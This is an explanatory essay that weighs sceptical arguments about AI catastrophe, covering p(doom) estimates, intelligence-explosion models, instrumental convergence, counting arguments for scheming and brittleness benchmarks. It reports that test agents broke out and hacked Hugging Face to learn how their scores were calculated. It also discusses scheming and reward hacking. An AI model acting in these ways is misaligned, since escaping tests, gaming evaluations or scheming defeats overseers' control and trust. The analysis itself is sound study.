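# Scepticism about AI danger, and how to judge forecasts by their track record

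## What the sceptics dispute

Sceptics about AI danger think that danger claims, meaning claims that advanced AI could cause very large harm, up to human extinction, overstate the risk. They may still think AI is useful, and some of the best-known sceptics build it for a living. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two routes to catastrophe that experts mostly fear. People could turn a very powerful AI system into a weapon, or they could lose control of it, which means that the system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to prevent or stop it. Neither catastrophe has happened, so both sides have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the accuracy of the forecasts that each side made earlier.

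AI systems have changed quickly, so the date of a sceptical claim matters. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that other mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer a day later. In July of that year, hundreds of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test calculated their scores. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the case at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before that break-in, concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose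 control.

### Who makes danger claims

Much of the alarm comes from people who build the technology. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes two colleagues who quickly backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones.

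Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind today's AI, are also deeply worried. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

Critics suspect that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are salesmanship, since they may raise a company's valuation and invite regulation that favours the leading firms. VandeHei and Allen reply that dozens of insiders have sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. This is decent evidence that the insiders are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, although they do see models before the public does.

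People in the field call their estimate of the risk "p(doom)", the probability of doom. The figures Scribner collected cover nearly the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and Hinton 10% to 20%, though Hinton calls every such number a wild guess. LeCun gives no figure but thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They also define doom differently. Some mean extinction, others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, and many give no date.

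The Forecasting Research Institute reduced some of that confusion in its 2023 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by asking two opposed groups of eleven people the same question. The question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years. Even with identical wording, the median answer of the concerned forecasters (people who give AI catastrophe a substantial probability) was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. The concerned forecasters were all specialists, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

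### The chain of claims

A gap of that size is easier to understand once the danger claim is divided into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does this for the version in which AI systems themselves seek power. He asks whether all of the following will hold by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities to these premises and reached about 5% overall. A year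 later his estimate was above 10%.

A slightly more general chain also takes in misuse by people:

1. AI becomes far more capable than it is now.
2. People give it power to act in the world, or it takes that power.
3. Its aims, or its users' aims, are harmful.
4. Safeguards fail.
5. The harm that follows is very large.

Every link has to hold, so the probability of the whole is a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\dots\times P(L_5\mid L_1,\dots,L_4)$$

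Here $L_1$ to $L_5$ are the five links and the upright bar means "given that". Two people can agree about four of the links and still reach very different overall probabilities. With invented numbers, a person who gives every link 80% ends up at 33%, while a person who gives four links 80% and the other 1% ends up at 0.4%, which is eighty times lower.

People easily forget that each link's probability is conditional on the earlier links. Safeguards that hold against today's systems might well fail against far more capable ones, so using today's failure rate for the fourth link will give too low an answer. The product also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith says that his is not the only version of the worry, and further routes would add to the total.

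### Where different sceptics break the chain

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, rejects the first step in the chain. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build a superintelligence, which he defines as a system much too capable for people to control. He says that nobody knows how to make one or whether it is possible, and that enlarging language models (the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots) will not produce one. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is also sceptical, and calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. The Riemann proof, which came ten weeks after Newport's essay, makes it riskier to base a case on what language models will never do, but it does not refute him, since a system can be superb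 at mathematics and still be easy to control.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They doubt that greater capability will lead to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved itself on smaller ones, and that engineers have many ways to limit what a program can access.

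The hacking of Hugging Face is awkward for this position because those agents got their access during a test, before any customer had decided to trust them. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They also think the episode supports their claim that bad behaviour would come to light while agents were still far from being able to do serious harm. Both the concessions and this claim seem fair.

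The dispute over aims is more technical. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training produces systems with alien goals that nobody can predict. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the start-up Mechanize, disagree. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that training shapes a system's behaviour closely and fairly predictably, and that developers can correct what goes wrong from one version to the next. Even if they are right, they have answered only half of the third link, because a perfectly obedient system used by someone who wants to start an epidemic would also satisfy it.

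LeCun's objection, at least in his interview with Forlini, is about the safeguards. He calls the summer's incidents "totally preventable" and blames leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test software. He may be entirely right about the engineering, but the link in the chain concerns whether safeguards will fail. LeCun also says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which a concerned forecaster could cite as support.

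Sceptics also dispute the size of the harm. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. He and two colleagues tried to disprove this by considering how AI might use nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They found extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible, as he explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A nuclear war that killed most people but left some survivors would not count as extinction, so the result is less reassuring about the survival of civilisation than about the survival of the species.

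Some sceptics dispute more than one step in the argument for AI danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, and he complains that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine with that motive would go on to kill everyone.

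Almost none of these sceptics think AI is harmless. Newport expects "cyber mayhem" and wants outside intervention against the leading companies. Marcus fears the concentration of power in those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor list job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, rising inequality and the decline of the free press, and they think these harms matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Barnett and colleagues worry about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. In the 2023 study, one participant in the sceptical group wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". That group's median estimate of the chance that AI will severely damage humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group.

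### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI often confuse how fast its capabilities grow, how fast it changes the economy, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, though the evidence for each is different. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, provide evidence about capability. Economic change also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society after its invention, which can lag far behind capability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old now, but they show why the number of users is a poor guide to economic effect. The chance of catastrophe depends on all the later steps that would lead to one, which neither test scores nor productivity statistics measure directly.

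The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study largely agreed about AI's future capability but disagreed widely about its danger. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. If such AI arrives, both groups will have been right about capability, but that will not show whether the concerned group's 20% or the sceptics' 0.12% was the better forecast of catastrophe. Near-term economic effects would not have quickly settled the disagreement either, because they were not a strong crux, meaning a question whose answer would change the minds of people who disagree.

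A person's forecasts about AI capability should also be judged separately from their views on extinction. Someone who said in 2023 that language models would soon stop improving made a bad forecast about capability and deserves to lose credit on that subject, but the mistake doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction. Likewise, a concerned forecaster who foresaw the pace of progress can't treat that as proof of their other claims.

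### Terms for judging forecasts

A forecast is a statement about the future definite enough to turn out right or wrong, preferably with a date and a probability. For example, the 2023 groups considered whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown.

Resolution is the ruling on whether the event happened, under criteria the parties set in advance. Good criteria are hard to write. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and they admit the prediction needs more precision. Until someone defines how big a lead is meaningful and sets a deadline, two honest judges could rule differently on the same results.

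A track record is the full set of checkable forecasts that a person or group has made, together with their outcomes. The set must be complete because admirers and opponents can each pick out the forecasts that support their view.

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened before. If nine out of ten similar projects finished late, the next one will probably be late too. With AI, people disagree about which past cases are similar. The sceptics in the 2023 study relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Disaster is far more common after such arrivals than in an ordinary decade, so the choice of class greatly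 affects the forecast before anyone has looked at an AI system.

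## The arguments that the danger is overstated

Sceptics make five main arguments: that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, that self-improving AI will run into diminishing returns, that present methods cannot produce a superintelligence, that a capable system need not seek power, and that talk of doom serves the AI industry or distracts from existing harms. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right, and different evidence would count against each.

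### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity, computers and the internet as their reference class for AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and firms deciding to use the products). These stages move at different speeds, and AI changes society only once people use it, so they expect the large effects to take decades however fast the methods improve.

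Electricity is their main precedent. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In high-stakes work the delay looks even longer. The authors compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a large part of the reason. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases the doctor has missed.

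The thesis also holds that people will stay in control of AI. It argues that they can do so without approving a system's every action or trusting its values, by using ordinary engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the cybersecurity rule that a program gets access only to what it needs. It predicts that firms will use these methods because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. It cites self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market while Cruise, which took more risks, lost its licence. It applies the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that seizes the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. On this view, a robot that took orders so literally would steal the first time someone sent it to buy paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone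 gave it more power.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them just by improving its own design.

The best reply is that gradual impact does not make a technology controllable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions but little evidence about the technology they are adopting. It also disputes the claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who work with AI. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and in 2017 he still argued that they could beat the best computer alone. But the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but attribute it to speed, which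 they think matters in few real tasks. The paper's counterexample is predicting protein structures, where people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

Diffusion figures are also limited as evidence about danger because they are averages over a whole economy, while loss of control might need only one careless organisation. AI companies are among the quickest adopters of their own systems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded that they neglected this internal use. Their essay also leaves out military AI, and an army at war may accept risks that a hospital would refuse. Still, slow adoption gives people time to notice failures and fix them, which helps a lot if the early failures are small.

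As of 2025, the authors had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where regulation did not prevent it. If banks or power companies began handing important decisions to agents within months of a model's release, without first trying them on smaller ones, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. The authors also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A system that persuaded staff to widen its access would therefore count against both the claim about slow adoption and the prediction about persuasion.

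### Why self-improvement might not run away

Gradual change becomes less likely if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that such an explosion would follow.

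That growth in intelligence would have to be extraordinary. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The philosopher Thorstad points out that rapid growth often slows down. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth and arrived at an infinite number of people by 2026.

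Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing, so he does not expect AI researchers to escape the problem.

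Bottlenecks are his other main reason. If a fraction $p$ of a process becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If nine tenths of the work is sped up by a factor of $s$, the whole can never go more than ten times faster, even if $s$ is infinite. In AI, the tenth that isn't sped up might be building chip factories or generating power. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

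Whether diminishing returns prevent an explosion depends on how fast they diminish. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a case where they do. If each generation of AI adds half as much intelligence as the one before, an endless series of improvements never gets beyond double the starting point:

$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\dots=2$$

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies with the harmonic series, $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$, whose terms also shrink but whose sum has no limit. That is correct, but the sum grows very slowly. At one generation a year, it takes more than 12,000 years to pass 10.

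The calculation therefore has to include time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that, when improvement comes in separate generations, capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the durations of the generations add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Enormous gains are not enough unless the generations shorten fast enough, in which case even small gains can be. For example, if generation $n$ brings a gain of $1/n$ and lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years, capability reaches infinity after about a century.

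Moore's law is also a more awkward example for Thorstad than it looks. Chips kept improving exponentially for those 43 years because the industry kept adding researchers and money, and if AI can do research, copying it is a quick way to add researchers. The question then is whether more researchers are any use without more computing power to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the answer turns on whether the two are what economists call gross complements. A standard formula for research output $Y$, made from computing power $K$ and thinking $L$, is

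$$Y=\left(aK^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $a$ is the weight on computing power and $\rho$ describes how well one input can replace the other. When $\rho$ is below zero they are gross complements, and output hits a ceiling that computing power sets. With equal weights, equal starting amounts and $\rho=-1$, an infinite supply of AI researchers would only double the output. When $\rho$ is above zero there is no ceiling. Sceptics expect complements because someone has to test ideas in costly experiments.

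Thorstad's arguments make a sudden leap to godlike intelligence look much less likely, and the people who predict one have not provided the strong evidence he asks for. But he allows that diminishing returns may not greatly slow progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A system somewhat better than the best human hackers or virologists could be very dangerous, and building one would not require an intelligence explosion.

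*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) explains that a few rounds of successful self-improvement would not refute Thorstad, because a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner. It proposes measuring each generation's gain and the time and resources it takes, and checking whether gains in AI research carry over to other fields. Several generations in a row with steady or growing gains, at shorter intervals and without a matching rise in computing power, would count heavily against him.

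### Limits of present methods

Newport doubts that the process will even start. He thinks a superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away". AI companies hope their models will find those innovations, but he dismisses this as an idea futurists have peddled since the 1960s. LeCun and Marcus have made related arguments for years. LeCun argues that a system which learns from text has no working model of the physical world and so cannot plan properly, and he favours systems that learn to predict how a scene will develop. Marcus argues that neural networks cope badly with unfamiliar cases and that developers will have to combine them with explicit symbols and rules.

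To conclude from this that AI is safe, a sceptic has to assume that catastrophe requires superintelligence, that larger language models will not become superintelligent, and that the companies have no other way to build it. Newport himself weakens the last assumption by stressing that AI is much broader than language models, and that quite different systems drive cars, beat people at games and were used in the work on proteins that won a Nobel prize. If so, AI could keep improving even if language models stopped. Besides enlarging their models, the companies also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers and connect them to tools.

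Results from the past year also weaken the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Williams reported that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result shows that a language model could run a company or a war, and failures on trivially altered tasks are real evidence for the sceptics. But language models keep doing things they supposedly could not do, and a critic who never says which of these things matter cannot be proved wrong.

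A fair test needs a named ability and a date, and Newport's essay gives neither. One test could be whether a system built around a language model can learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee would, without special preparation by its makers. Another could be whether a model can discover one of the innovations Newport says are missing.

Even if the argument is right, it is mostly a reason to expect the danger later. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, and LeCun wants to build the kind of system he thinks language models can never become.

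### Capability without a drive for power

People who expect that very capable systems would seek power usually cite instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Whether a machine's goal is to fetch coffee or make paperclips, it will do better if nobody switches it off and it controls more resources.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the idea of instrumental convergence conflates three claims of very different strength: that power is useful to many agents, that many agents pursue it, and that they pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that AI is dangerous needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

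Concerned forecasters answer that training might leave an AI system without such scruples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such instructions. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do, since people often know that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

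Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence idea with a mathematical model. He asks how well anyone could predict the behaviour of an agent that faces a tree of choices and has random final goals. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, the agent can do at least as well by taking it, whatever its goals. Often, though, each choice closes off something that the other leaves open, and then the better one depends on the goals. So knowing that power is useful may help little in predicting ordinary decisions. It helps more in predicting what an agent with a good chance of absolute power will do, because such power leaves nearly everything open. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring about today's systems, but not very reassuring about the cases that worry people most.

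A separate dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting it. Only a fairly narrow range of goals would lead an honest system to do well in training, but a schemer could do well with almost any goal, because it behaves well as a means to its later aims. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so other things being equal, training should find one.

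In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody. A neural network can do well on its training examples by learning the underlying rule or by memorising the answers. There are vastly more ways to memorise, because a network that memorises can do anything on new examples, so by the same logic networks should almost never learn rules. They consider a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of input-output tables that fit all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those tables are useless on new sums, yet networks do learn to add. Networks learn the rule even though they can also represent bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these often lay close to the good networks that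 ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how the possibilities are divided up. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a follow-up essay from May 2026, illustrates this with an old puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the edge, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

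Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming has a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less" of arising spontaneously. Their critics have two good answers. The first, made by several people in the discussion under the essay, is that the parody counts the wrong thing. Training chooses among settings of a network's internal parameters, and far more of those settings correspond to a simple rule than to a complicated one. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn rules. The worry about scheming remains, because a simple goal may still be the wrong one. The second answer is that new examples expose a network that has merely memorised, but a competent schemer would pass those tests too.

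Rejecting an argument for scheming is not enough to justify giving scheming a probability of 0.1%. Dropping a bad argument leaves you uncertain, and a probability that low requires positive evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some, such as networks' bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input does. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a similar bias could instead lead training to settle on a simple and dangerous pattern, even when the data fully specify good behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the route from training to unwanted long-term goals as "very unlikely to plausible".

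Experiments with simple systems support both sides. A program trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix this. So training can instil the wrong goal, but developers can sometimes correct it with a small change to the training once they know what is wrong.

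The strongest evidence against this argument would be a capable, ordinarily trained system that behaved well when observed but consistently pursued some other long-term aim when it thought nobody was watching. The Hugging Face break-in falls short of that, because the agents broke in to do well on the test they were already taking.

### Motives and distraction

Many critics focus on the people who make claims of danger instead of the claims themselves. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists let the AI industry set the terms of the debate and assumed that the technology's makers must know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that predictions of doom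 and promises of paradise are two forms of the same hype. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, adds a financial motive, arguing that apocalyptic talk helps an industry that seeks huge sums from investors.

A speaker's motive affects how much their word is worth, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{they warn}\mid\text{danger is real})}{P(\text{they warn}\mid\text{danger is not real})}$$

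Suppose you put the probability of danger at 5%, and an expert warns you who would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so your estimate should rise to about 17%. If the expert profits from alarm and would warn you 80% of the time either way, the warning is not evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 5%. The expert's motive can be a reason to disregard the warning, but it is not a reason to lower your estimate to 1%.

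A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take a claim on trust, for example when an insider hints at alarming results that the company has not published. It matters much less when the reasons are public, as with Carlsmith's premises, which anyone can examine without knowing who pays him. Scrutiny of motives also has to apply to everyone, including sceptics who build AI and would lose money if governments restricted it.

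Financial motives don't explain some of the warnings well. As Ball notes, Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, long before the present boom. Ball answers that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. He may be right, but then he is accusing them of error rather than dishonesty, and to prove an error he has to examine whether their claims are true.

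His point about expertise is stronger. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on epidemics, nuclear war or politics, all of which matter to whether humanity would survive. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. A sensible version of this argument is that people who think AI could end the world are more likely to join a company's safety team, so agreement within such a team is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who started out with different views. Ball also says that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, which is a claim about its track record and has to be checked by counting them.

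A different argument is that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. This could be true even if the danger were real. The argument assumes that concern about one harm reduces concern about another, but worrying about one might make people worry more about the other. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues that recent reports of AI's destructive power justify both fear and aggressive regulation. The article appeared in The Nation, a left-wing magazine with no obvious reason to help technology companies raise money.

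If the warnings are a sales tactic, they should fade when they start to cost the companies money. It would be evidence against that theory if executives kept supporting strict, expensive limits on their own firms. Private messages in which executives laughed at the risk would be strong evidence for it. If laws against present harms advanced fastest when people talked most about extinction, that would be evidence against the theory that such talk distracts from those harms.

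### Which argument carries the weight

Some of these arguments can be combined. The bottlenecks Thorstad describes make it more likely that institutions will have the time Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The argument from motive is compatible with any of the others because it involves no claim about AI systems.

A sceptic can consistently say both that present methods cannot reach superintelligence and that very capable AI will be easy to control, but it is hard to support both claims with the available evidence. Much of the case for easy control comes from language models, which understand moral reasons and tend to generalise in the way their developers want. If superintelligence needs a different design, as LeCun thinks, that evidence is about a different kind of machine. If language models can reach superintelligence, the evidence is relevant, but the claim about present methods is wrong.

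Two sceptics can also give the same probability of catastrophe for opposite reasons. Suppose both say 0.1%. One sees a 1% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence this century and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The other puts the chance of building one at 50% and the chance of catastrophe after that at 0.2%. If someone builds one, the first sceptic's estimate should rise to 10%, but the second's should rise only to 0.2%.

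## Controlled tests of brittleness and adaptability

People who doubt that present methods can produce a superintelligence often cite experiments in which a capable AI system fails at something easy. Most of these experiments measure brittleness, which is failure when a task is changed in ways that should not matter. Others measure adaptability, the ability to handle new kinds of task with little or no special preparation. Many of the best-known results date from 2022 to 2024 and concern systems that now have successors. Later tests show which of the weaknesses have lasted.

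### School maths with small changes

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths that needs only the four operations of arithmetic. They turned each problem into a template whose names and numbers could be changed, then filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 new problems that take the same steps to solve as the originals. A model should do about equally well on both sets if it has learned the method, but worse on the new problems if it has partly memorised the published ones.

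Most of the 25 models did worse. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%. Changing the numbers generally lowered scores more than changing the names. But OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at 95%, so even in 2024 this part of the test mainly lowered the scores of weaker models.

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With such clauses added, GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%. The score of o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), dropped from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and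 are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The result for changed names and numbers has not held up well. A score from only 100 problems is imprecise. If you treat the problems as a random sample, the margin of error on Gemma2-9B's 87% is about 6.6 percentage points either way:

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times 0.13}{100}}\approx 0.066$$

The model's eight-point fall is only just outside that range. Drops across many models also aren't independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would seem to get worse.

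Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the original problems were slightly easier in one respect, because the new ones contained larger numbers. They reran 20 of the 25 models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others, and only eight showed a significant change. The larger numbers could account for the change in four of them. When they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, or asked for a short computer program instead of written sums, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any version of the test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, although they don't share those assumptions.

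However, Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o's score fell 32 points on that test, which is much too large a drop to be chance, so the weakness was real for the models of 2024.

The drop in accuracy caused by irrelevant text has since shrunk. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways to make 4,473 tests. The four models tested were already old by then, but three were newer than any in the 2024 study. One, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 98% of the unaltered problems and scored 97% when Golsefid inserted irrelevant sentences, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. The inserted sentences were not the clauses used in 2024, so the comparison between the two studies is rough.

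Golsefid also found a weakness that greater capability had not fixed. Some test problems had an impossible premise, which the models should have pointed out. The three commercial models did so only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise usually worked through the arithmetic and gave a number. The smallest model, Microsoft's phi4-mini, did so 47% of the time. All four were much better at noticing that a problem lacked essential information, with scores of 92% to 95%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, graded the responses, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

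Irrelevant information can still distract newer models, but how much depends on the model and the task. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant statements to logic problems. Performance fell least for a group of models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and considerably more for others. Longer reasoning does not reliably help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that the more closely a distraction resembles the question, the longer models reason and the more often they get the answer wrong. In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tested agents that use software tools, reasoning models were less robust than ordinary ones in most of the scenarios. The reasoning models sometimes made up facts to make a faulty input seem sensible.

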